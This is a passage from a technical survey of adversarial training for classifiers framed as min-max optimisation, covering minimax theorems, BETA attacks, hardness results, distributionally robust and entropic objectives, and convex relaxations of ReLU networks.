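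If a non-robust feature has a positive weight, the attacker shifts its mean in class +1 from μᵢ to μᵢ − ε, which is at most 0. The learner's best response is then a weight of zero or less. If the weight becomes negative, the attacker shifts the mean the other way, and the learner's weight returns to zero or above. The weight of each non-robust feature therefore changes by at least its current size in every round.

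The effect appears even with one feature. Let x equal the label y, so that μ = 1, and take ε = 2 and λ = 1. Against any positive weight, the attacker turns x into −y, and the learner's best reply is w = −1. Against w = −1, the attacker turns x into 3y, and the learner's best reply is w = ⅓. The weights then alternate between −1 and ⅓ indefinitely. The robust objective, including the penalty on w, is 4.5 at w = −1 and about 1.39 at w = ⅓. It is only 1 at w = 0, which the alternating weights never reach.

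The general proof uses data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p, and many non-robust features weakly correlated with the label. Each non-robust feature has a positive mean below ε/2. If there are enough of these features and λ is large enough, the learner puts a substantial share of its weight on them in every round, so the weights cannot converge.

An equilibrium still exists. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each robust feature by ε towards the other class, but each non-robust feature by only |μᵢ|, so that its mean becomes 0 in both classes. The non-robust features then no longer help to predict the label, so the learner gives them zero weight. The attacker has no reason to change these shifts, because perturbing a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight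 on all non-robust features. Minimax equality therefore holds here, although the hinge loss is convex in δ instead of concave.

Their theorem is compatible with the 2020 proof by Rafael Pinot and colleagues that deterministic players have no equilibrium, because the attackers in the two games behave differently. Pinot's attacker leaves an example alone if perturbing it would not change the prediction, whereas the attacker in the game of Balcan and colleagues perturbs every example, as in standard adversarial training.

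### Reconciling the cycle with convexity

Alternating exact solutions can cycle even though the robust loss of a linear classifier is convex, because the learner minimises the loss on last round's perturbations rather than the robust loss. The two losses are equal at the current weights, but the loss on last round's perturbations can be far lower elsewhere. In the example with one feature, w = −1 is the best reply to x = −y, with an objective of 0.5. Once the attacker responds, the objective rises to 4.5.

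A gradient step uses only the slope of that loss at the current weights, which is also a subgradient of the robust loss. Short steps are therefore safe even though the full best reply isn't. Another way to avoid the cycle is to write the worst perturbation in closed form, substitute it into the objective and minimise the result directly. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it also gives non-robust features zero weight.

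They compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weakly informative features, each with mean 0.01, and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. With ε = 0.02, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% robust accuracy. Optimal adversarial training scored 70% on both, as expected of a classifier that relies on the robust feature. On the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per round, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and about 80% for optimal adversarial training.

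On MNIST, the two methods were about equally robust with one gradient step per round, but the robust accuracy of alternating training fell by 10% with two steps and by almost 20% with three. The single-step result follows from the algebra, though Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. As long as no weight is zero, both methods compute the same gradient at the start of a round, and they differ only once the learner has updated the weights while the perturbations stay fixed.

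PGD training normally makes one parameter update per attack, so it resembles the version that worked. The theorem is mainly a reason to avoid reusing adversarial examples for many updates or training a model to convergence on a fixed set of them.

### Minimax equality for unrestricted classifiers

The two orders of play can again give the same value if the classifier may be any function. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, study two classes and let the classifier score inputs with any function that meets a technical condition (Borel measurability). The attacker chooses a distribution of perturbed inputs for each class and may move no input by more than ε. The loss must be a non-negative, non-increasing function of the score in favour of the correct label, fall to zero as that score grows, and satisfy a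 mild continuity condition. The logistic and hinge losses meet these conditions.

Under these conditions, the best achievable loss is the same whichever player moves first. In 2021, Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog proved the equivalent theorem for the classification error when the data has a probability density. Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to losses that a computer can minimise more easily, and removed the density condition.

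When the loss is convex, both players again have convex problems. The attacker can randomise by splitting the probability of a single input among several places, so the expected loss is linear in the attacker's distributions. The classifier can set its score at each point independently, so the average of two allowed classifiers is also allowed, and a convex loss gives a convex problem. For non-convex losses, the proof replaces the problem with a convex one and shows that both have the same minimum.

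For example, suppose all inputs in class −1 are at −1, all inputs in class +1 are at +1, and the classes are equally common. An attacker with ε = 1 can move both classes to 0. The classifier's best score there is 0, which gives a logistic loss of 0.69. If the classifier moves first, it can limit the loss to the same value by giving every input a score of 0. It cannot do better, because the attacker can always move both classes to 0.

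In this theory, every optimal attack is the strongest possible attack on every optimal classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples computed for one network often fool another. They hope, but do not prove, that real networks come close to the optimal classifier, as this explanation requires. How to compute the optimal attack remains an open problem.

A network with a fixed number of weights usually can't change its score at one input without changing it at others, and representing the average of two such networks' outputs may require a larger network. The set of functions it can represent is therefore not convex in general, so a gap between the two orders of play can reappear.

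The theorem also concerns the whole data distribution and can provide very little information about a finite training set. If images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, an unrestricted classifier can give every point in each ball the correct label with unlimited confidence. Both values are then zero, but this does not help to train a network that has to generalise to new images.

Frank and Niles-Weed take their result as a reason to update the classifier and the attack distributions together, instead of computing a new attack at each step. Several groups have since tried this approach. The theorem supports it for unrestricted classifiers but does not guarantee that the approach will work for a network.

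### When the attacker needs a different loss

The theorems above assume that the classifier minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises. Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre and colleagues, including Cevher, dispute this assumption in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). The ultimate aim of adversarial training is to reduce the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Gradient methods can't optimise this error because it jumps between the two values, so adversarial training uses the cross-entropy loss for both players instead.

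Minimising cross-entropy works for the classifier because cross-entropy, divided by ln 2, is never below the classification error, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the number of mistakes. But an attacker who raises that upper bound may fail to raise the error itself.

Consider an image with ten possible labels. One perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

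With K labels, a correct prediction can have a loss as high as ln K, which is 2.30 for ten labels and 4.61 for a hundred, while a wrong prediction can have a loss as low as 0.69. With only two labels, both limits are 0.69, and maximising cross-entropy is the same as maximising the score of the wrong label relative to the correct one. The objection therefore applies only to problems with three or more labels.

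A low robust loss limits the worst-case error, even if the perturbation with the highest loss causes no error. However, this bound may be needlessly loose. Robey and colleagues overstate this problem when they conclude that the usual substitution "voids all guarantees" on robustness.

Their alternative is a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimisation problem is used in another. For each wrong label j, the attacker maximises the negative margin, which is the score of label j minus the score of the correct label. The attacker keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin over all wrong labels. If this maximum is positive, the perturbation causes an error; otherwise, no allowed perturbation does. The classifier minimises the cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. That loss also bounds the worst-case error and is never higher than the maximum cross-entropy.

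The resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong label. On CIFAR-10, ten steps per label require 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD. The guarantee about margins requires an exact maximum, which is NP-hard to find for ReLU networks in general.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested each under five attacks. They saved both the final network and the one that did best on held-out images during training. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. TRADES and another variant of adversarial training, MART, also use ten attack steps.

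| Training method | Unaltered images, best network | Under attack, best network | Under attack, final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA training is about as robust as the other methods with early stopping and clearly more robust without it, because its accuracy barely falls towards the end of training. Robey and colleagues argue from this that robust overfitting results from using the wrong loss for the attacker. BETA did avoid the problem in this experiment, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker. Robust overfitting is a difference between robustness on training images and robustness on test images, and a better attack on the training images does not obviously reduce it.

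BETA, the simple 30-step attack from Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, does better as a test of robustness. On nine strong networks, accuracy under BETA was within 0.17 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack. One of AutoAttack's components, which also targets differences between class scores, did as well as BETA or slightly better with the same number of steps. So the objective seems to matter more than the details of the search.

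### How hard min-max problems are in general

Without convexity and concavity, one might settle for a local solution, where neither player can gain more than a small tolerance by making a short move alone. Daskalakis and colleagues show that such solutions always exist if the loss is smooth and the permitted moves are short enough. If the players may move anywhere, even deciding whether an approximate solution exists is NP-hard.

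Finding a local solution is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general finite game. Search problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, and finding one is like finding the end of a path in a directed graph. Each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so a path that begins somewhere must also end somewhere. But the graph can be exponentially large, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the end.

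Daskalakis and colleagues prove that any algorithm limited to function values and gradients can need exponentially many queries to find a local min-max solution. Minimisation is much easier. Gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a smooth function in a number of steps proportional to 1/tolerance.

Their hardness proof uses constraints that couple the players, so that the choices open to one depend on what the other has chosen. But in adversarial training, the attacker's norm ball is the same whatever the network's weights are. The theorem left open whether such separate constraints, known as product constraints, make the problem easier.

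Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, show that the min-max problem is PPAD-hard even if each player chooses a point in a hypercube. Earlier proofs relied on coupled constraints to keep the two players' choices close together. Without these constraints, a player who gains by copying the other faces an opponent who gains by moving away, as in the game with loss (x − y)². The new proof uses a loss whose solutions normally give the answer to one PPAD-hard problem. If a solution has the players too close together in some part of the construction, it gives the answer to a second PPAD-hard problem instead.

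Minimising a fixed function differs from min-max optimisation in having a measure of progress, since each sufficiently short step of gradient descent lowers the function's value. When one player descends while the other ascends, no such measure exists in general, and the players can cycle. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves a weaker form of hardness for problems in only two dimensions. It also lists several related results from 2026, including exponential query bounds over hypercubes as the dimension grows and PPAD-hardness for quadratic losses.

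Under standard assumptions, these theorems rule out an efficient method that finds a local equilibrium for every smooth loss. Like the NP-hardness results for ReLU networks, they concern only the hardest cases. Adversarial training also doesn't need a local equilibrium, since a network with a low robust loss is useful whether or not the attacker and classifier are in balance.

### What changes if the attacker's problem is easy

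Gradient methods can efficiently find near-stationary points of the robust loss if the loss is concave in the attacker's choice and the constraints are separate. Separate constraints are essential, because *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard with coupled constraints, even when the loss is concave in the attacker's choice.

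*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) determines how many gradient computations this takes in the worst case. With exact gradients, the number grows as 1/r³ for a tolerance r, up to a logarithmic factor. With noisy gradients, such as those from random batches, it grows as 1/r⁶. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as many computations with exact gradients, and a million times as many with noisy ones. For ordinary smooth non-convex minimisation, the corresponding factors are 100 and 10,000.

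These lower bounds apply to methods that change a coordinate only after some gradient has been nonzero in that coordinate. They match the performance of the best known algorithms, so no method of this kind can do substantially better on every such problem. Networks lack the concavity that the algorithms need, so the algorithms' guarantees do not apply to networks.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality is a weaker condition than strong concavity. It requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the shortfall from the maximum. Every point with zero gradient is then a global maximum, although there may be many of them. Mądry and colleagues observed a looser version of this when their attacks ended at different perturbations with similar losses.

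*Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) studies a method in which each player takes one gradient step per round. Let κ be the smoothness of the loss divided by μ. The attacker's steps must be larger than the classifier's by a factor of order κ², or the method can fail to reach a stationary point even with exact gradients. For κ = 100, this factor is 10,000, up to a constant. Even with the best ratio, the method is slower than a smoothed alternative. PGD training avoids this difficulty by giving the attacker several steps before each parameter update, which requires more computation.

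Some games between neural networks do have a convergence guarantee. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) considers games in which each player controls the weights of a two-layer network. The loss is not convex in these weights, but it is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, a structure called hidden convexity. When the players alternate gradient steps, with high probability they approach a Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

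The proof shows that wide networks with suitable random starting weights stay close enough to their starting point for the hidden structure to remain usable. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and an interaction between the networks that is linear in each network's outputs. The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs each, this is about 40 billion hidden units per network, ignoring constant factors.

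Standard adversarial training also has a different structure. The perturbation passes through the classifier's own layers, so there is no reason to expect the loss to be concave in anything the attacker controls. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a related theorem for players who choose the inputs of fixed networks, which is closer to an attack, but it assumes random weights, whereas adversarially trained networks have learned weights.

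## Training against the worst distribution

In some of the games above, the gap between the two orders of play closed once a player could choose a probability distribution instead of a single move. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives the attacker this choice from the start, but limits which distributions are available. For a set 𝒫 of distributions, the problem is

min over θ of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ L(θ, x, y) ].

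If 𝒫 contains only the distribution of the training data, the attacker has no choice and the problem is empirical risk minimisation. If 𝒫 contains every distribution produced by moving each input within its norm ball, the problem is adversarial training, because in the worst of these distributions, every input has its worst perturbation. Most of the research concerns sets between these two.

### Reweighting examples or moving them

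One family of sets uses f-divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E_P[log(p/p₀)], where p and p₀ are the new and original probabilities. It is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that was impossible before. An attacker limited by an f-divergence from the training data can therefore make hard examples more common, but usually can't create new ones. If 90% of the examples have a loss of 0.1 and the rest have a loss of 2, the mean is 0.29. Without changing any images, an attacker who may double the share of hard examples can raise the mean to 0.48.

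The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the minimum total cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, where moving a unit of probability from z₀ to z has cost c(z, z₀). A Wasserstein set can include distributions with images that are not in the training data, so it suits attacks on inputs. If changing a label has infinite cost, the attacker can change only the inputs.

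A Wasserstein budget limits the average cost of perturbing the data, whereas adversarial training limits each perturbation separately. With squared distance as the cost, a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of the inputs by 1 and the rest not at all. Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, prove that the worst-case losses under the two kinds of limit differ by at most a constant times the radius. They use this to justify solving the pointwise problem in place of the distributional one. But if the loss has a bounded slope, the loss on unperturbed data also differs from the distributional worst case by at most a constant times the radius, so the result is weak evidence that the two attackers do similar damage.

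### Charging the attacker for each perturbation

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed budget with a price γ per unit of transport cost. Their attacker solves

max over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W(P, P₀) },

where Z is an input with its label, ℓ is the loss, W is the Wasserstein distance and P₀ is the distribution of the data. Without a shared budget, the attacker can decide about each example separately. The maximum is therefore the average over the data of

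φ_γ(θ; z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }.

This looks like the inner problem of adversarial training, with a penalty in place of the norm ball. The penalty has a large advantage because it can make the problem concave even when ℓ is the loss of a neural network.

Suppose the input is a single number, the second derivative of the loss is never above 4, and the cost is (z − z₀)². The cost has second derivative 2, so the second derivative of the penalised objective is at most 4 − 2γ, and the objective is strongly concave for any γ above 2. When the input has several coordinates, the same argument applies to the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. If that eigenvalue never exceeds H and the cost is the squared Euclidean distance, any γ above H/2 is enough.

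The loss ℓ(z) = 1 − cos 2z meets this curvature bound exactly. At z₀ = 0 and γ = 1, the penalised objective has two equally high maxima, at about −0.95 and +0.95, with a local minimum between them at 0. A gradient search that starts at 0 stays there because the slope is zero. At γ = 3, the only maximum is at z = 0, so the search starts at the solution.

Strong concavity makes it possible again to solve the inner maximisation accurately, because there is a single maximum and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. It also rules out ties between maximisers, which can make a training step raise the robust loss. Wang and colleagues had to assume strong concavity, whereas here it follows from the penalty.

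In return, the attacker becomes timid. Since the objective curves downwards at a rate of at least 2γ − H, the worst perturbation has length at most

‖∇ℓ(z₀)‖ / (2γ − H).

Raising γ makes the inner problem easier by confining the attacker to smaller changes.

ReLU networks have no curvature bound because of their kinks, and a larger penalty doesn't help. For example, |z| is the sum of two ReLUs, and around z₀ = 0 the objective |z| − γz² has tied maxima at ±1/(2γ) however large γ is. Sinha and colleagues prove that the penalised problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. They recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

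### The convergence theorem and the certificate

Assume that the gradients of ℓ change at bounded rates, that γ exceeds H/2, and that each attack comes within e of the maximum of the penalised objective. Sinha and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, the squared gradient of the average φ_γ, averaged over T updates, is in expectation at most

σ√(8ΛΔ/T) + 2B²e/(2γ − H).

Their version scales the cost differently, so γ appears there without the factor of 2. σ, Δ and B are defined as in Wang and colleagues' theorem, and Λ bounds how quickly the gradient of φ_γ changes with θ. Both terms grow without limit as γ approaches H/2. The theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, because the outer problem is still non-convex. If the loss is also convex in θ, the method approaches the global minimum at a rate of 1/√T.

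The penalty also provides an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which an ordinary attack cannot do. For any distribution P within transport cost ρ of P₀,

E_P[ℓ] ≤ γρ + E_P[ℓ] − γ W(P, P₀) ≤ γρ + E[φ_γ].

The first inequality holds because W is at most ρ, and the second because φ_γ comes from the best penalised attack. The bound holds for every γ and ρ, and is exact when ρ equals the average cost of the perturbations the penalised attacker chooses.

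If γ is 2 and φ_γ averages 0.05 over a set of test images, the average worst-case loss for ρ = 0.01 is at most 0.07. An attacker who moves each image by at most 0.1 in ℓ2 distance stays within this limit. By the earlier argument about low average losses, such an attacker can fool the network on at most about a tenth of the images.

The certificate requires the exact value of φ_γ, so it depends on strong concavity holding at every input the attacker might choose. Sinha and colleagues check this condition only approximately, by computing the Hessian at the data points. Extending the certificate from the training set to new data adds an error term that grows with the complexity of the network. They acknowledge that this term may be too large for security applications, and they leave it out of their plots.

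### How well the method worked

Sinha and colleagues trained a tiny network with γ = 2 on artificial data in which a circle separates two classes. The learned boundary was nearly symmetric, like the data, when the network used ELUs, but lopsided when it used ReLUs. The certificate, without its error term, was almost equal to the worst-case test loss at robustness levels near the one reached in training.

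The MNIST experiments used γ ≈ 0.37, which made the penalised objective strongly concave for 98% of the training examples. Every method compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Under PGD attacks, the network trained on this objective made fewer errors than networks trained with PGD or the fast gradient sign method at a matching ℓ2 radius. Its training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

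These perturbations are much smaller than those used by Mądry and colleagues. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with a squared ℓ2 length of about 70.6. At γ = 0.37, it would have to raise the loss by about 26 to offset the attacker's penalty for its size. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to train against a stronger attacker, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data. Their network was more robust to small perturbations than networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks at this larger budget, but less robust to large ones. They describe their method as a heuristic in that range.

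They also applied the penalty to reinforcement learning, where an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, an adversary shifted the state that followed each action. In the original environment, the ordinary and robust agents both lasted about 400 steps. With a heavier pole, the ordinary agent averaged 150 steps and the robust agent 334. With gravity five times stronger, the averages were 190 and 399. Training against small, general disturbances therefore helped the agent handle physical changes it had not trained on, although the comparison did not include any other robust method.

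### From the mean to the maximum

An f-divergence can also limit attacks on inputs if one measures it from random noise instead of the training data. Let U be the uniform distribution on the perturbation set S. Because U covers all of S, reweighting it can concentrate probability near any perturbation. With a KL penalty at price 1/t, the attacker's problem has a closed form:

max over P of { E_P[L] − KL(P‖U)/t } = (1/t) log E_U[exp(tL)].

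The attacker's best distribution, P*, reweights each perturbation in proportion to exp(tL). For any other P, the attacker's objective is below the right-hand side by KL(P‖P*)/t, which is never negative.

For small t, the right-hand side is approximately the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance of the loss. The right-hand side tends to the mean loss as t goes to 0 and to the maximum loss as t grows. For the earlier model with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 8, it rises from 2 as t goes to 0 to 3.05 at t = 0.15 and 7.86 at t = 10. A model with a constant loss of 3 gives 3 at every t, so it is already better at t = 0.15.

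The formula predates its use against attacks. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies it with an entropic risk function from 1972, and *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) describes it as a canonical risk measure in mathematical finance. In machine learning, *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) apply it across training examples. In those papers, a large t puts more weight on hard images, rather than on hard perturbations of each image as it does here.

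If L is convex in θ, so is the entropic loss for every positive t. The entropic loss also smooths out the kinks where the corollary to Danskin's theorem fails. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients at all perturbations, with weights proportional to exp(tL). In the earlier example with tied gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1), this average approaches (0.5, 1) for large t, and a step in the opposite direction lowers both tied losses. In general, a step is guaranteed to lower only the smoothed loss, and it may have to be very short because the curvature of that loss can grow in proportion to t.

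### Why sampling fails for large t

One can estimate E_U[exp(tL)] by drawing M perturbations at random and averaging exp(tL). But as Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014) explain in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, the draw with the largest L dominates this average when t is large, so the estimate may be far from the true expectation.

The earlier linear classifier illustrates the problem. Random signs shift its score by ±0.0001 for each of 10,000 inputs, so the total shift is at most 1.0. If the loss is the total shift, the entropic loss is exactly (10,000/t) log cosh(0.0001t). The largest shift in a million draws is typically about 0.05, and no estimate of the entropic loss from those draws can exceed their largest shift.

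| t | Exact entropic loss | Typical upper limit on an estimate from a million draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.434 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.931 | 0.05 |

When t is moderate, the draws that contribute most to the exact average have shifts near 0.0001t. Beyond t ≈ 500, these shifts are larger than any likely to appear in a million draws, so the estimate is already unreliable at t = 1,000.

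The largest usable t grows very slowly with the number of draws, M. For a Gaussian quantity, Rohwer and colleagues find that it grows like √(ln M), so doubling the t that a thousand draws allow takes about a trillion draws. For a bounded quantity, it grows like a power of M that depends on how rare values near the maximum are. When a loss is linear over a box with d dimensions, that power is 1/d, and doubling t eventually takes 2ᵈ times as many draws. Error bars may not show that t is too large, because the usual ones are valid only up to half of the largest usable t.

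Piat and colleagues nevertheless use this smoothing to prove that training converges to critical points of the pointwise robust problem, without assuming convexity or concavity. In their proof, the smoothing shrinks to zero while the number of random samples grows at a suitable rate. This avoids solving the inner maximisation, but an image with thousands of inputs could require an enormous number of samples.

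A better estimate needs samples that already favour high losses. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues use a closely related objective, (E[L^q])^(1/q), which is the mean loss at q = 1 and tends to the maximum as q grows. They start with random perturbations and use gradients to shift the sampling gradually towards a distribution proportional to L^q. They then estimate the objective from the geometric mean of the losses along the way, and report far better estimates than plain sampling gives. However, each sample takes several gradient computations, and they concede that this extra computation makes the objective less feasible for training than for evaluation.

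### Learning a distribution of attacks

Adversarial distributional training (ADT) searches for a useful distribution directly. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) were concerned that training on one attack can leave a network open to others. In their tests, a network trained with feature scattering had 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 37.45% under an attack on its internal features.

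With no limit on the attacker's distribution, the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues prevent this by adding λ times the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, to the attacker's objective:

max over P of { E_P[L] + λ H(P) }.

The maximum over all distributions with a density on S is the entropic loss with t = 1/λ, plus a constant that does not depend on θ. The maximiser is unique because entropy is strictly concave. But sampling from it is difficult, so the attacker is restricted to simpler distributions.

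In the most direct version, each pixel has its own mean and standard deviation. The algorithm draws Gaussian noise with these values, maps it into the interval from −1 to 1 with tanh, and multiplies it by ε. It then adjusts the means and standard deviations over seven gradient steps, with five noise samples per step, which makes training about five times slower than PGD training with the same number of steps. To save time, a second version trains a separate network to output the means and standard deviations. Restricting the distributions this way can bring back local maxima and ties, so the concavity of the unrestricted problem doesn't guarantee that the search succeeds.

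On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the direct version of ADT correctly classified 50.56% of images under every gradient attack tested, compared with 48.26% for PGD training. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 87% for both. On CIFAR-100, the direct version reached 27.13%, compared with 24.49% for PGD training. The advantage on CIFAR-10 was smaller when both methods used early stopping and better-tuned regularisation, with accuracy under 100-step PGD of 55.01% for ADT and 54.20% for PGD training.

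The entropy term seems to contribute to the gain, since robustness improved as λ increased from zero and fell again when λ became too large. Attacks sampled from the learned distributions were about as damaging as PGD attacks but more varied. Across 100 test images, the average distance between two attacks on the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Dong and colleagues argue that training on varied attacks flattens the loss around each image, and their measurements of the loss's curvature are consistent with this.

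### Limiting the damage to ordinary accuracy

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, also replace the worst perturbation with a distribution, but they reach it differently, by minimising the average robust loss subject to a cap on the ordinary loss. The cap limits how much accuracy on unaltered images the model can lose in becoming robust.

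To remove the inner maximum, they introduce a number s for each example and require s ≥ L(θ, x + δ, y) for every δ in S. Minimising the average of s gives the robust loss. The problem is called semi-infinite because each s is a single number with infinitely many constraints. In the theory of constrained optimisation, each constraint has a multiplier that measures how much it matters, and here the multipliers form a probability density over perturbations. Robey and colleagues give the optimal density as

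p(δ) = max(0, L(θ, x + δ, y) − μ) / κ,

where μ is a cutoff and κ makes the total probability 1. Perturbations with a loss below μ get no probability, and those above it get more as their loss rises.

They conclude that finding a worst perturbation is not essential for solving the robust problem, and Robey's 2025 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents the framework as a theoretical foundation for gradient-based attacks. A small example shows the limits of this conclusion. Suppose the loss is L(δ) = δ on the interval from 0 to 1, so its maximum is 1. Under their density, the mean loss is 1 − (1 − μ)/3, which is 2/3 for μ = 0 and 0.967 for μ = 0.9. It approaches 1 only as all the probability concentrates at δ = 1. The density is optimal for an attacker who must keep it spread out by a certain amount, but matching the worst case still requires finding the region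 where the loss is highest.

Their algorithm, DALE, uses μ = 0 as an approximation, which makes the probability of a perturbation proportional to its loss. Its attack steps are PGD steps with added noise. After each update, the algorithm raises the weight on the ordinary loss if that loss exceeds the cap and lowers it otherwise. The table gives some results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

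| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, cap 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, cap 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, cap 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

With a cap of 0.8, DALE beat PGD training on both measures. Robey and colleagues attribute its robustness to the changing weight, because no fixed weight they tried reached 50% under attack. But a fixed weight of 0.1 beat the cap of 0.5 on both measures, so the adaptive rule does not always give a better compromise. The table also does not show how much of the gain comes from sampling perturbations, since the other methods in it differ from DALE in more than their attack.

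## Convex bounds and convex reformulations of network training

Penalising large perturbations can make the attacker's problem concave, but it also changes the attack. Three other lines of research keep the norm ball and instead change the quantity that training minimises, the set of networks it searches over, or the width of the network. Each recovers part of what convexity guarantees for linear classifiers.

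| | Convex relaxation | Convex reformulation | Very wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner problem | A computable upper bound replaces the maximum | Exact, for a restricted set of networks | Unchanged, so attacks are still approximate |
| Outer problem | Non-convex | Convex | Nearly convex close to the initial weights |
| Architecture | Deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones | One hidden layer and one output | Mostly one hidden layer, with a huge number of units |
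| Scale reached | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 600 small images in two classes | Proofs, at widths far beyond those in use |

### One ReLU as a triangle

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, relaxed the attacker's problem. Suppose perturbations of an image can move the input ẑ of one ReLU anywhere between −1 and 2. The output z = max(0, ẑ) then follows a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (2, 2). The relaxation allows every point of the triangle with these three corners:

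z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ (2ẑ + 2)/3.

At ẑ = 0 the real output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 2/3. A unit whose input range extends to both sides of 0 is called unstable. If the range lies on one side of 0, the ReLU is linear over it and needs no relaxation.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle makes all the constraints linear, so the worst case can be found with a linear program. The relaxed problem allows every combination of ReLU outputs that a real attack can produce, plus some that no input can produce, so its worst case is at least as bad as the true one.

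Nothing is lost with a single unit. A linear function over a triangle is lowest at a corner, and all three corners are real pairs of input and output. The bound becomes loose when several units depend on the same input. Take a two-class classifier with one input x and the score

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

in favour of the correct label. If the unaltered input is 0.5 and ε = 1.5, the input to the first unit ranges over [−1, 2] and the input to the second over [−2, 1]. The lowest true score is 0.5, at x = 1. At the same x, the relaxation allows the first unit to output 4/3 while the second outputs 0, which gives a score of 1/6. This is still positive, so it proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The logistic loss is 0.474 at the true worst case and 0.613 at the relaxed one.

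### A bound from a dual solution

For a real network, the linear program has variables for every unit, and one would have to solve it for every image and every wrong label. Wong and Kolter avoid solving it by using its dual problem. Any feasible solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid bound on the original's optimal value.

In the example, a dual solution amounts to a choice of a number α between 0 and 1. The first unit outputs at most (2x + 2)/3. The second outputs at least 0 and at least x − 1, so it also outputs at least α(x − 1). Hence

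f(x) ≥ 1.5 − (2x + 2)/3 + 2α(x − 1).

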